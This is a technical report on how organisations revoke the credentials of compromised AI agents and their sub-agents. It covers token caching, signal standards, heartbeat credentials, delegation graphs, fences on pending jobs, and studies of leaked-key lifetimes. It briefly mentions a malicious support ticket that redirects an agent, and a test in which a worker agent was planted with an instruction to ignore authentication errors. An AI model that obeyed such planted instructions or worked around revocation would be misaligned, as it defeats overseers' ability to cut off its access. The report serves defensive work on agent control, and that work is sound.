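If the database checks the agent's token with the issuer on every call, it rejects the first call after the issuer records the revocation. The database may cache each answer to reduce traffic, but Richer warns that a revoked token can then continue to work. For example, if the database caches answers for five minutes and last checked the token at 13:54, it accepts the token until 13:59 even if the issuer records the revocation at 13:55. The database must not keep an answer beyond the token's expiry time, and Richer suggests that highly sensitive systems not cache answers.

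### Self-contained tokens and refresh tokens

When a database checks only a self-contained token's signature and expiry time, a revoked token keeps working until it expires. A one-hour token can work for up to 60 minutes after the team revokes it, or 30 on average if revocations come at random moments. API Evangelist points out that binding the token to a key, as DPoP does, doesn't shorten this delay, because it doesn't check whether the organisation has since withdrawn the authority the token grants.

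Refresh tokens make short-lived access tokens practical. The issuer can look up a refresh token and refuse it, so revoking it normally blocks the next renewal. The access token is hard to revoke, but it soon expires. If the team waits for it to expire before revoking the refresh token, the thief can renew at the last minute and gain another hour.

### Cloud sessions and certificates

A program starts a cloud session by presenting a longer-lived credential, or proof of where it is running, and receives temporary credentials. Deleting the longer-lived credential does not necessarily end the session. If the provider cannot recall the temporary credentials, an administrator may be able to change the permissions of the role behind them, for example by denying every request from sessions that began before 13:50. The provider checks permissions when a request arrives, so the denial takes effect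 once the change has reached its servers. It also interrupts legitimate programs that use the same role until they start new sessions. The administrator still has to disable the longer-lived credential, or anyone who stole it can start a new session.

Certificates, like self-contained tokens, carry an expiry date and an issuer's signature. To revoke one, the certificate authority that issued it adds it to a signed list of revoked certificates or marks it as revoked in a service that reports the status of individual certificates. The gateway has to check one of these sources. If it downloads the list once a day, a certificate may keep working for most of a day after it is revoked. The gateway also needs a rule for when it can't reach the source. Accepting unchecked certificates would let an attacker keep using a revoked one by blocking the check, but refusing them would stop every agent during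 a fault at the certificate authority.

### Notices between systems

Under the Shared Signals Framework, a system that learns of a security problem notifies the others. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains identity standards, approved the framework in September 2025 together with two sets of events. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) mainly covers changes during a session, and RISC covers changes to accounts. RISC's events include a disabled account and a compromised credential, according to slides from FOSDEM, a conference on free and open-source software.

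The sender, called a transmitter, is typically the company's identity provider, the system where staff and agents sign in. An application that receives the notices is called a receiver. The receiver first sets up a stream with the transmitter, which then sends signed events through that stream. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event. One of them, "session revoked", can identify a single session. It can also identify a combination, such as a user and a device, and it then applies to every session that matches.

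A "credential change" event reports that someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential. The named credential types include passwords, certificates and hardware security keys but not API keys, although a transmitter and a receiver may agree on further types. An event can include both the time of the revocation and the time the transmitter wrote the message. A company could use these two times to measure part of its own delay. They are 168 seconds apart in one of the specification's sample messages, though that figure is only an illustration.

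*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a July 2026 draft, sets the minimum that products must support to work together. The transmitter can push events to the receiver, or the receiver can poll for them at intervals. Polling is the default if the receiver doesn't specify a method, and a receiver that polls every five minutes can add up to five minutes to the delay. The draft sets no polling interval and no time limit for acting on an event.

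A product can comply by supporting only one of three uses: session revocation, credential changes or device compliance. Two compliant products might therefore support different uses, so a buyer should ask specifically about session revocation. Compliant products identify the subject of an event by an email address or by an issuer and account identifier. An agent with its own account at the identity provider can easily be identified this way, but an agent that runs on a shared API key may have no identifier to put in the event.

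The receiver can request a test event at any time, but this shows only that the stream works, not that the receiver would end a session. Liu and colleagues showed in their gateway test that a receiver can store a revocation while the gateways behind it continue to accept calls.

*Agent Authenticator* proposes also sending revocation notices to the agent's machine. A separate program there would keep the agent's keys in secure hardware and destroy them when the identity provider reported a revocation. No one can copy a key out of the hardware, so destroying it leaves no copies, whereas deleting an ordinary API key from the machine would leave any stolen copy intact. The proposal had no full implementation when it appeared in November 2026.

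### Global Token Revocation

A security team often knows which account is compromised but not which tokens the account has. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes that a security tool or identity provider send the issuer a single request identifying a user, and that the issuer then revoke all of that user's tokens. Unlike a request under the 2013 procedure, this one can come from a party other than the client and does not have to include a token.

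The issuer must revoke every active refresh token and make the user sign in again before it issues new tokens. It should also invalidate access tokens, but Parecki accepts that this may be impossible when they are self-contained. He mentions that issuers could instead distribute a compressed list of token statuses to receiving systems, similar to a list of revoked certificates. The issuer's success reply means only that revocation has begun. If both sides support Shared Signals, the issuer may later send a "session revoked" event to report that it has finished. That report covers only the issuer's part, as Liu and colleagues note, and requires no receipts from gateways.

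Parecki's proposal fits people better than agents. If an agent acts under an employee's account, the request signs the employee out of every device connected through that issuer. If the agent has its own account, somebody has to decide how it will sign in again without restoring the thief's access. A false request could lock out many users at once, so Parecki recommends that each sender use a narrowly limited credential and be able to revoke tokens only for its own users. The latest version of the draft expired in August 2026 without formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, so a company can't assume that its suppliers support it.

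### When the systems belong to different companies

Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, uses the Drift theft to argue for shared revocation signals. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells identity products. The theft affected more than 700 organisations, which each relied on Drift's tokens separately and had no common way to warn one another. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August 2025, but Cloudflare, one of them, heard about the theft only on 23 August.

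Earlier detection would have stopped the copying from Salesforce, which had gone on for ten days before the revocation, but a faster signal probably would not have. However, the data stolen from Cloudflare included 104 API tokens, which revoking Drift's access did not disable. With an immediate warning, Cloudflare could have started disabling them three days sooner.

Kolhe also writes that connected organisations have no standard way to receive a revocation signal, but the OpenID Foundation had approved one six months before the article appeared in March 2026. Companies still had to set up streams with one another and decide whose signals they would act on.

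South, writing for the OpenID Foundation in October 2025, considers existing OAuth methods adequate for an agent that uses several tools inside one organisation. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" across organisations and where agents delegate to other agents. This is partly because some newer tokens let their holder make a more restricted copy and pass it on without contacting the issuer, so the issuer may not know who has the copies. Sending every delegation through the issuer makes revocation simpler but each delegation slower.

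South describes two routes besides Shared Signals. OpenID Provider Commands let an identity provider instruct an application to end an account's session, whereas a CAEP event only reports what has happened. The other route builds on SCIM, a protocol companies already use to create and remove staff accounts across many applications. An experimental extension gives each agent its own SCIM record, including an owner. Deleting the record would start the agent's removal from all connected systems, each of which would also take the agent off its access lists so that no permissions remain. This would work for the support agent's database account, but not for a storage key that a developer created directly with the cloud provider.

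### Short lifetimes compared with active revocation

Suppose the support agent calls the database 20 times a minute. The table compares five arrangements for its token, assuming that the database refuses any token it can't check and that agents renew their tokens at evenly spread times. The delays start when the issuer records the revocation of both the access token and the refresh token.

| Arrangement | Messages to or from the issuer per hour | Longest delay | Effect of a ten-minute outage at the issuer |
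|---|---|---|---|
| Database asks on every call | 1,200 | Until the next call | All calls fail for ten minutes |
| Database keeps each answer for five minutes | 12 | 5 minutes | Calls begin to fail within five minutes |
| Self-contained token, five-minute lifetime | 12 | 5 minutes | Calls begin to fail within five minutes |
| Self-contained token, one-hour lifetime | 1 | 60 minutes | About one agent in six loses access for a time |
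| One-hour token with pushed notices | 1, plus a notice for each revocation | Seconds if the notice works, 60 minutes if it fails | As for one-hour tokens, and revocation notices may be late |

When an agent uses one system, five-minute tokens give the same protection as storing the issuer's answer about a token's validity for five minutes, and both take 12 messages an hour. If the agent uses the same token at four systems, each system has to check with the issuer separately. That takes 48 messages an hour, while renewing the token still takes only 12. But with stored answers, each system can have a different delay, so the database could check on every request while a less sensitive service checks every ten minutes.

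Pushing revocation notices to the systems that accept an agent's one-hour token adds little traffic and usually cuts the delay to seconds. If a notice is lost, however, the token can keep working for up to an hour. Combining the notices with five-minute tokens would reduce that limit to five minutes. Heartbeat credentials similarly lapse unless a central service keeps confirming them.

South argues that time limits are poorly suited to fast-acting agents. If a credential expires after five minutes, an agent that makes ten calls a second can make 3,000 calls before then. Shorter lifetimes reduce that number, but a limit on the number of actions would restrict it more directly.

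The best large-scale evidence on expiry and revocation comes from the web. In *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026) studied certificates that stayed valid after the owner had lost or given up the domain name. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they collected 52.2 million certificates for newly registered domains. About 675,000 of these outlasted the ownership of their domain and then expired or were revoked during the study, a median of 75 days after the ownership ended.

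Certificate authorities revoked only 28,900 of the 675,000 certificates, or 4.3 per cent. Revocation cut the median leftover life of those certificates by 82 days, or 92 per cent. The rest stayed valid until they expired, so if each revocation removed about 82 days, the average reduction across all the certificates was only three and a half days. Shorter lifetimes would reduce leftover life even if nobody noticed that a domain had changed hands. Most of the certificates had 90-day lifetimes, and Valapu and colleagues estimate that the planned move to 45 or 47 days would cut the median leftover life roughly in half.

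The 82-day figure may overstate the protection. The study treats a certificate as unusable from its revocation date, but a browser that doesn't check for revocation could still accept it. The share of leftover certificates is probably lower across the web as a whole, because new domains are unusually likely to disappear quickly.

Valapu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Ethereum Name Service, which links domain names to cryptocurrency wallets. Its older method checks who owns the domain only once. Of 1,882 such links, about 24 per cent were still active after that ownership had ended. A newer method checks the domain's records on every use, and more than 10,000 of its links had stopped working after the owners' records disappeared. The researchers recommend checking on every use as the best defence, followed by limited lifetimes.

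The study's low revocation rate is a better guide to what happens to forgotten credentials, such as the storage key of an agent that a company retired last year. Without an expiry date, that key would work until somebody remembered to revoke it. The rate doesn't predict how a company would respond to a compromised agent, because a company under attack has a much stronger reason to act than someone who gives up a domain and has little reason to think about its certificate.

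### Revoking the support agent's credentials

The support agent has four credentials of its own for three services. The delays below are measured from when the responder acts, assuming the database checks only the token's signature and expiry time.

| Credential | Action | Expected delay | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh token for the database | Revoke it at the database's issuer | Until the next attempted renewal, once all the issuer's servers have the record | The responder submits a damaged copy and still receives a success code |
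| Access token for the database | Revoke it at the issuer and block the agent at the database | Up to 60 minutes without the block | The issuer shows the token as revoked while the database accepts it |
| Cloud storage key | Delete the key and deny any sessions started with it | The provider's propagation time, which the company should test | A session outlives the key, or another program that shares the key stops working |
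| API key for the model provider | Delete the key in the provider's console | Until the next request, plus the provider's propagation time | Other agents share the key and stop too |

Revoking the refresh token comes first, and blocking the agent at the database is the most useful extra step. In the example, blocking it at 13:55, when the last issuer recorded the revocation, would have saved 35 minutes.

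If the company has connected its identity provider to the database, a responder might be able to revoke both database tokens with a single action in the identity provider. Other companies issued the storage key and the model provider's key, so the responder would probably have to delete each one separately. Deleting the model provider's key would not stop a thief from using the storage key to read the stored files.

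## Cutting off sub-agents and work already under way

Suppose the support agent has two sub-agents working in the database, one summarising old tickets and the other updating customer records. If a responder revokes only the parent agent's tokens, both sub-agents may keep working. Even after every token has stopped working, jobs that the agents submitted earlier may still run.

### Tokens derived from other tokens

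A sub-agent can get its token through token exchange, in which a program gives an issuer one token and receives another, often with narrower permissions. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes this as a one-time event that creates no "tight linkage" between the two tokens. An issuer may extend a revocation from the original token to the new one, but the standard doesn't require it. Issuers don't usually add a refresh token, but they can do so for a program that must keep working after the original credential becomes invalid. A sub-agent with one could keep renewing its access long after the responder had cut off the parent agent.

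Lodderstedt and colleagues' revocation procedure may not revoke a derived token either, because the token may come from a different issuer with no record of the original approval. In the example, the thief's last token expires at 14:30. If the thief exchanges it at 14:25 with a second issuer that checks only the signature and expiry time, the new one-hour token works until 15:25. The second issuer can prevent this by never letting a derived token outlast the original.

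Old permissions can also resurface. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe a sub-agent that is offline when the company revokes its parent's authority and later presents a stored permission. They recommend that the system carrying out an action check all the agent's ancestors immediately beforehand. Restoring an agent from a backup carries a similar risk because it can bring back the agent's old identity. Under their scheme, a restored agent gets a new identity and needs a new authorisation, even if its code is identical.

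### Jobs that no longer check the token

Suppose that at 13:40 the records sub-agent scheduled a batch of database changes for 16:00. The database checked the token when it accepted the batch and may not check it again. If it doesn't, the changes will take effect 90 minutes after the last token expires at 14:30, and time-to-revoke, measured from the alert, will be 180 minutes instead of 90. A team that watched the database for an hour after 14:30 would stop before the batch ran.

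Zhu and Wang list many other things that can outlive a token, including queued messages, timers, automatic retries and transactions that a provider has prepared but not completed. In one of their examples, a controller receives confirmation that a task has been cancelled, revokes the token and detects that the agent's process has exited. All three signals are accurate, but none covers a queue that has already accepted a message from the agent, and another worker uses that message to complete a reservation.

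Cancelling work often does not guarantee that it stops. In the Model Context Protocol, support for cancellation is optional, and the client cancels by sending a notification that identifies the request to end. The stop functions in common agent frameworks also do not reliably prevent further effects.

### Heartbeat-bound credentials

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) calls revocation "extremely hard or even impossible" for tokens that the receiving system checks without contacting another system. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (May 2026), Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, proposes a way around this problem for sub-agents.

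Under this scheme, the support agent regularly signs a proof of life, called a heartbeat, and sends it to its sub-agents. Each heartbeat contains the number of the current ten-second period. When the records sub-agent calls the database, the database sends it a random challenge. The sub-agent signs the challenge together with the latest heartbeat. The database then checks four things:

- the heartbeat is recent enough;
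- the support agent signed it;
- the sub-agent's credential belongs to that parent;
- the sub-agent signed the reply.

These checks need only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, so the database can run them even when it can't reach the issuer. The company cuts off both sub-agents by stopping the support agent's heartbeats, without having to get a revocation notice to anyone.

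The parent can also cut off one sub-agent by no longer sending it heartbeats. But both sub-agents use the same heartbeat, so this works only if the excluded one can't get a copy from the other.

The longest time a sub-agent can continue after the heartbeats stop is:

**freshness window + heartbeat interval + clock error**

With the recommended ten-second interval and a 30-second freshness window, that comes to 40 seconds if the clocks agree, or 41 if they differ by one second. The interval is added because the database counts whole periods. It accepts a heartbeat from the current period or any of the previous three, so one signed at the start of a period remains usable for 40 seconds.

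If the company stops the support agent's heartbeats when the owner approves the revocation at 13:45, both sub-agents lose access to the database within 41 seconds. At 20 calls a minute each, they could still make about 27 calls between them.

### What the heartbeat tests found

Deochake tested the scheme on a four-level tree of 49 agents, with one agent at the top, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake stopped the top agent, all the others lost access within 16 seconds. The settings for this test gave a limit of 20 seconds, rather than the recommended 40. A separate measurement at the 40-second setting came to 39.2 seconds.

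The sub-workers lost access as quickly as the coordinators, which is useful because a long chain of delegation can slow other methods down. With heartbeats, longer chains require more checking, since the number of signatures to verify grows with the number of levels. In one smaller test, an agent on the third level kept access for 8.16 seconds, slightly over the eight-second limit, although Deochake counts the test as passed.

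Another test used five live workers on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model. With one-hour OAuth tokens, the workers made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds after their parent stopped, and their tokens still had most of an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and none after that. Deochake also planted an instruction telling a worker to ignore authentication errors. The worker kept trying, but all ten attempts failed.

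Deochake claims a 90-fold reduction compared with OAuth (3,600 seconds divided by 40), assuming a newly issued one-hour token that keeps working until it expires. Compared with a five-minute token, the reduction is 7.5-fold. A database that checks every call with the issuer would cut off access sooner than either heartbeats or five-minute tokens. Heartbeats are most useful when the database can't reach the issuer, or when checking every call would be too slow.

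### When heartbeats fail

The most serious failure is theft of the key that the parent uses to sign heartbeats. The thief can then keep producing valid heartbeats for the sub-agents, or for anyone who has copied their keys, so stopping the support agent no longer helps. The company has to tell every system to reject the parent's key, and revocation again depends on that message arriving. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware that never releases it. An intruder who controls the parent's machine might still make the hardware sign heartbeats, but only until the company shuts the machine down.

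The 40 seconds also exclude the time it takes to detect a problem. If a malicious ticket redirects the support agent, the agent keeps signing heartbeats until somebody notices and stops it.

If the database's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the limit rises to 70 seconds. A fast clock shortens the limit but can make the database refuse valid agents. A parent can sign heartbeats in advance to cover a planned disconnection, but a sub-agent with ten minutes' worth of heartbeats can keep working for about ten minutes after the parent stops.

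Lost heartbeats can halt legitimate work. If the support agent takes a minute to restart, the database will refuse both sub-agents until new heartbeats arrive. In a simulation of 100 sub-agents in which one heartbeat in ten was lost, the system wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of attempts. The simulation treated each loss as independent, but a real network fault could stop every heartbeat at once.

Every system that accepts the credential must also support the scheme. If the company added the checks to its customer database, they wouldn't affect the cloud storage key. They also wouldn't stop the 16:00 batch unless the database checked authority again before running it.

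### A sub-agent with two parents

Suppose the company's billing agent also uses the records sub-agent to correct addresses on invoices. If the team cuts off every agent below the support agent, those corrections stop too.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking the link between two agents instead. Their method, VERA, represents delegation as a graph in which each link is a signed record that one agent has authorised another. Starting from the original source of authority, here the company, it finds every agent that it can reach through valid links. It then removes the revoked link and repeats the search. The agents to cut off are those it reached the first time but not the second. For a graph G and a link e, that set is:

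reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

If the company revokes its link to the support agent, the second search no longer reaches the support agent or the ticket sub-agent. It still reaches the records sub-agent through the billing agent, so the invoice corrections can continue.

The graph also has to include agents outside the company. If the ticket sub-agent passes text to a translation agent at another firm, the translation agent should lose the authority it received this way. A search of the company's own records could miss that agent.

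Liu and colleagues tested the method with LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and 13 of the combinations included an agent with more than one parent. In 320 cases, an agent lost one link but still had another valid parent. VERA preserved the agent in all 320, whereas cutting off the whole branch stopped it every time. Both results follow from the definitions, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies them correctly. In another comparison, a search limited to one organisation's records missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed into another organisation.

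It is harder to say how common shared agents are in practice. Liu and colleagues also found that 31 of 47 workflow graphs from open-source LangGraph applications had a step with more than one parent. But these graphs show how work moves between steps, which may differ from who authorised whom.

When a team revokes several links at once, VERA has to remove them all before it repeats the search. For example, if the team revokes both the support agent's and the billing agent's links to the records sub-agent, software that checks each link separately against the original graph finds another valid parent both times and leaves the sub-agent running. In tests on random graphs, checking links separately missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of the sampled sets of links.

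VERA assumes that authority from either parent is enough. A refund that needs approval from both support and billing would require a different rule. Revoking one link is also the wrong response if the sub-agent itself may be compromised. For example, if the malicious ticket reached the records sub-agent, the team should cut that sub-agent off completely, even though the billing agent still needs it.

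The method identifies which agents should lose authority but doesn't deliver the revocation to the systems those agents use. Liu and colleagues addressed delivery two months later in their gateway test.

### Testing whether the old authority is finished

If the records sub-agent is allowed to keep working for billing, it may still hold jobs and tokens that came from the support agent. Zhu and Wang propose a test for whether a revoked source of authority, which they call a root, can still cause new effects. In the example, the root is the company's approval for the support agent. When that approval can no longer cause new effects, it has reached what they call "root-scoped authorization quiescence", even if agents working under other approvals are still active.

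The issuer first retires the approval so that nobody can create or extend permissions under it. In the same step, it finalizes the list of systems to check and records the messages in transit between them. Each system then sets up a fence, a rule that refuses any later attempt to commit an action under the retired approval.

If the database checks the fence when it runs a job, it refuses the 16:00 batch. But if it made its final decision when it accepted the batch at 13:40, the method treats the changes as already committed and lets them go ahead, provided the database supplies a receipt. The responder would then have to cancel the batch separately.

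The systems must also account for all remaining work. Each job must have ended, lost its ability to cause new effects, moved to another valid approval, or passed its final check before the fence took effect. Messages must be tracked separately because two systems can correctly report that they have no work waiting while a message is travelling between them. Each message therefore has a unique identifier, and the records must show that the receiver accepted or refused it, or that it expired.

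The invoice corrections can move to the billing agent's approval if that approval is current and sufficient by itself. The move requires a new authorisation decision that covers exactly the remaining work. Changing the parent's name in the sub-agent's record isn't enough. A job that needs both approvals cannot continue after the company revokes either one.

The evidence then decides which of the three verdicts mentioned earlier applies:

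- **Still live:** there is proof of an open job, an unaccounted message or an action that a system accepted after its fence went up. One such finding is enough, even if other evidence is missing.
- **Undetermined:** there is no such proof, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.
- **Finished:** every system on the list has a fence, and the records account for all the work and messages.

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases, each with a registered expected outcome.

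| Situation tested | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Task cancelled, with no other action | 2 | The late effect went through |
| Approval retired, but no fence | 1 | The late effect went through; still live |
| Approval retired and fence in place | 2 | The system refused the effect; finished |
| Same protection after a restart, or against a process with outdated information | 2 | The system refused the effect; finished |
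| Shared job moved to another current approval | 1 | The job continued; finished |
| Two effects accepted before the fence, both with receipts | 1 | Finished |
| Job still open or message still in transit | 2 | Still live |
| Missing fence, or a system that gave no usable evidence | 2 | Undetermined |
| Conflicting or invalid records, or only part of the required authority | 4 | The system refused the invalid attempts |

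All 17 outcomes matched the expected ones. The five cases in the first three rows are the most informative because they differ mainly in how the controller intervened. In each, a worker had already scheduled an effect and acknowledged a cancellation request before trying to carry the effect out. The fence stopped the effect, but cancelling the task or retiring the approval without a fence did not. A separately written checker matched all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

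The tests ran locally with simulated effects and no outside providers, so they don't show that real services can supply the necessary evidence. As with the completion rule for gateways, a verdict covers only the systems listed in advance. If the cloud storage provider is listed but can't enforce a fence or report on outstanding work, the verdict may remain "undetermined" indefinitely.

For the support agent, the verdict at 14:30 would be "still live" if the responder knew about the 16:00 batch and the database had no fence to stop it. If the database couldn't list its scheduled jobs, the verdict would be "undetermined", even though every token had expired.

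## How long organisations take to revoke access

Trying a leaked key is the most direct way to find out whether anyone has revoked it. Two security companies and a group of university researchers have done this with thousands of keys that developers left in public. Their tests show roughly when a key stopped working, but not always when its owner learned of the leak. In surveys, which cover the time after discovery, security staff report much faster revocation than the tests have found.

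### Keys that leaked in 2022

GitGuardian scans public code changes on GitHub for credentials and checks whether they work if the issuing service makes that possible. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports what happened when the company retested keys it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70 per cent still worked in January 2025, and over 64 per cent in January 2026. Fewer than one in ten of the surviving keys stopped working during 2025. At that rate, half of the keys still working in January 2026 would still work in 2033.

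One of the report's headings describes the result as 64 per cent of all secrets leaked in 2022, which is too broad. The sample misses the fastest revocations because it leaves out any key revoked before GitGuardian first checked it. It also excludes keys that nobody outside the company can test. According to GitGuardian (2026), the issuers of about 46 per cent of critical secrets offer no way to check them. The report doesn't give the number of keys retested, and it counts a key from an abandoned hobby project the same as one from a bank.

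The retest measures the exposure window from the leak onwards, not time-to-revoke. Many of the owners probably received a warning, because GitGuardian automatically emails the person who published the code and sent 2.5 million such emails in 2025. But that person may not control the account behind the key, or may have left the company.

GitGuardian again attributes this to teams' fear of breaking something, because copies of a key may be in build systems, container images and other teams' code. That is plausible, but the retest can't show whether a team was afraid to revoke a key or everyone had forgotten it.

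### Testing keys after a warning

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, came closer to measuring time-to-revoke because they warned the owners and then kept testing the keys. They searched a September 2025 archive of about ten million websites, recorded as a browser would load them, and found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. More than half of the 9,746 emails they sent to the affected organisations bounced, but about 71 per cent of the organisations received at least one.

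On the day the first warning emails went out, 1,175 keys worked. Two weeks later 865 still did, and when the study ended after 172 days, 660 (56 per cent) did. The median time from warning to revocation was therefore more than 172 days. Most of the owners who acted did so in the first two weeks, when about 22 keys a day stopped working, compared with little more than one a day after that.

The rule recommended earlier measures time-to-revoke from an outside warning, whether or not anyone read it. That is harsh in this case because many of the warnings went to general addresses, such as a company's "info" mailbox. There was also no comparison group of owners who received no warning, so some of the 515 revocations might have happened anyway.

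The owners were quicker to hide their keys than to revoke them. The number of keys visible on the websites halved in two weeks, from 1,405 to 706, while the number that still worked fell by 26 per cent. By day 172 the number of visible keys had risen to 1,019, which Demir and colleagues attribute to accidental re-exposure.

Some owners had a reason not to revoke. One company explained that it had meant its AWS key to be public, that the key could only add records to a single data stream, and that it monitored the stream for junk. The 50,000 most popular sites and the least popular ones both revoked keys less often than the sites in between. Demir and colleagues suggest that the biggest sites may use one key in many processes and that the smallest may lack the staff to respond.

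The paper's 12-month average is how long a key had been visible on the web, not how long it took to revoke. Demir and colleagues estimated it by looking for the keys in older copies of the same pages.

### Keys on code-hosting sites

Joe Leon of Truffle Security, which makes the scanning tool that Demir and colleagues used, ran a similar test on GitHub. For *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, he took 10,000 working keys that developers had published in September and October 2023 and checked each one daily for 31 days. At the end, 74 per cent still worked. Most of the revocations came in the first three days. A month-long test doesn't support the "never" in the title, although GitGuardian's results suggest that most of the remaining keys would keep working for years.

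For *Leaked and Still Live*, Truffle Security scanned two other hosting sites, GitLab and Bitbucket, in autumn 2025 and told users and partner companies about more than 22,000 working secrets. Six months later, 80.9 per cent of the secrets still worked. By the company's count, 63.7 per cent of the developers had not tried to fix the leak. The most common failed fix was to overwrite the file, which leaves the old key in the repository's history.

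Part of the difference between 74 and 80.9 per cent may come from how the company chose the keys. If ten keys leak every day, and their owners revoke nine within a day and the tenth after a year, a scanner that monitors new leaks finds mostly keys that last a day. A single scan of everything published finds about nine of those that still work and 365 long-lived ones. The GitLab and Bitbucket scan covered 16 years of code, so it mostly found keys that had already survived for some time. The website study has the same bias. Leon's test has much less, so 74 per cent after a month is the more useful figure for new leaks.

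| Test | Keys | Clock starts at | Share still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leon | 10,000 newly published on GitHub | Publication | 74% after 31 days |
| GitGuardian | Confirmed as working in 2022 | Leak in 2022 | Nearly 70% in January 2025, over 64% in January 2026 |
| Truffle Security | More than 22,000 on GitLab and Bitbucket | Scan in autumn 2025 | 80.9% after six months |
| Demir and colleagues | 1,175 on websites | Warning to the owner | 74% after 14 days, 56% after 172 days |

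In each of these tests, more than half of the keys still worked when the test ended, so the results give only a minimum for the median time to revoke.

### Two reported medians

Truffle Security (2026) gives a median time-to-revocation of 13 days in a one-sentence summary of findings from more than a billion code changes in public and private repositories. In that summary, the company doesn't say when the 13 days start or whether the median includes keys that still work. If it does include them, the figure is hard to reconcile with the company's own test on GitHub, where 74 per cent of keys lasted at least 31 days, though teams may revoke keys in private repositories faster. If it doesn't, the figure describes only keys that were eventually revoked. Without a published method, the median can't serve as a benchmark.

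Verizon's 2025 breach report, as quoted by GitGuardian, gives a median "remediation" time of 94 days for secrets leaked on GitHub. That figure comes from only 141 cases, and remediation may include deleting the file but leaving the key active. *Leaked and Still Live* and *Keys on Doormats* both found many repairs of that kind. So did *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of the add-on packages that give agents new abilities. After disclosure, credentials were removed from the code of 107 repositories but remained in more than 50 independent copies of those repositories.

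### When the issuer acts first

An issuer can revoke a leaked key without waiting for its owner. In research with Google, GitGuardian matched leaked private keys to web certificates and sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations. Fewer than 10 per cent responded. The researchers then contacted the certificate authorities, and all the affected certificates were eventually revoked.

Issuers differ in how willing they are to disable exposed keys themselves. Truffle Security's chief executive, Dylan Ayrey, said in an interview for Risky Bulletin's *Inside CISA's disastrous secrets leak* (2026), which his company sponsored, that OpenAI and Slack do so but AWS and Google mostly don't. In the website study, however, AWS keys had the most revocations of any service (122, or 55 per cent), while many OpenAI and Slack keys disappeared from the websites but continued to work.

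Where a key leaks may matter as much as who issued it. GitHub passes suspected keys to participating issuers as soon as somebody publishes them, but an issuer may never learn of a key embedded in a company's website. Truffle Security found that AWS keys leaked on GitHub were roughly four times as likely to be revoked as those leaked on GitLab or Bitbucket.

The company also showed that the technical part can be quick. In a demonstration, an automatic check found a working GitHub token in newly published code and revoked it 12 seconds after publication. No person had to read an alert, find an owner or decide anything, and the token did not support a production system.

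### What security staff report

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, asked 383 IT and security professionals about revocation in an online survey in August and September 2025. Oasis Security, which sells tools for managing non-human identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The alliance's announcement, *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), reports that 24 per cent of organisations take more than a day to rotate or revoke a credential that may have leaked, and 30 per cent take more than a day to triage a high-severity leak.

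The other 76 per cent may not all revoke access within a day. Some respondents may not have known how long it takes, and "rotate or revoke" lets a team count issuing a new key even if the old one still works. The two results also seem inconsistent. If respondents timed revocation from the exposure and revoked only after triage, at least 30 per cent should have needed more than a day. They may have timed it from the end of triage instead, or pictured a less serious case for the revocation question. Some teams may also revoke first and investigate later.

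The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed more than 500 security professionals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*. About 85 per cent were in the United States. Greene (2026) found in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* that 68 per cent of organisations detect identity attacks within 24 hours and 55 per cent contain them in that time. Sponsors also paid for this survey but had no part in its design or analysis, so it is the more independent of the two surveys.

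An organisation can contain an attack without revoking anything. The starting point of the 24 hours is also unclear. They could run from the start of the attack for both detection and containment, or the time to contain could start at detection. If both run from the start of the attack, 13 per cent of organisations notice an attack within a day but need longer to stop it. If containment is timed from detection, the 13-point difference doesn't measure any stage of the response.

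SANS also asked about routine rotation, which limits how long an undiscovered theft can last. In the detailed answers, 8 per cent of organisations rotate more than three quarters of their non-human credentials every 90 days, 59 per cent rotate fewer than half, and 15 per cent don't know. The remaining 18 per cent or so apparently rotate between half and three quarters, which would mean that about 26 per cent rotate most of their credentials that often. The summary of the *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) therefore seems to overstate the problem when it reports that 92 per cent fail to do so.

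Two other 2026 surveys asked specifically about agents. Akeyless, which sells software for managing secrets, surveyed 400 leaders and reported an average of 14 hours to detect a compromised agent, which doesn't include the time to revoke its access. In Palo Alto Networks' survey, 37 per cent of respondents could revoke agents' credentials, but this figure doesn't show how long revocation takes.

### Why the surveys and the tests disagree

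The 14-hour average is broadly consistent with the SANS result, but both are far shorter than the 183 days that organisations in IBM's study took to identify real breaches. Respondents who estimate a typical detection time can't include compromised agents that nobody has found, and those would raise the average most.

The revocation surveys also covered a different population, since they reached people who work in security, whereas the leaked keys belonged to everyone from hobbyists to banks. A company with a security team may well revoke keys faster than the average owner of a leaked key. Truffle Security chose GitLab and Bitbucket partly because it believes they have more corporate users, and it still found four fifths of the keys working after six months, but it didn't report results for companies separately. Nobody has compared the revocation times an organisation reports with how long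 it takes to revoke its own keys.

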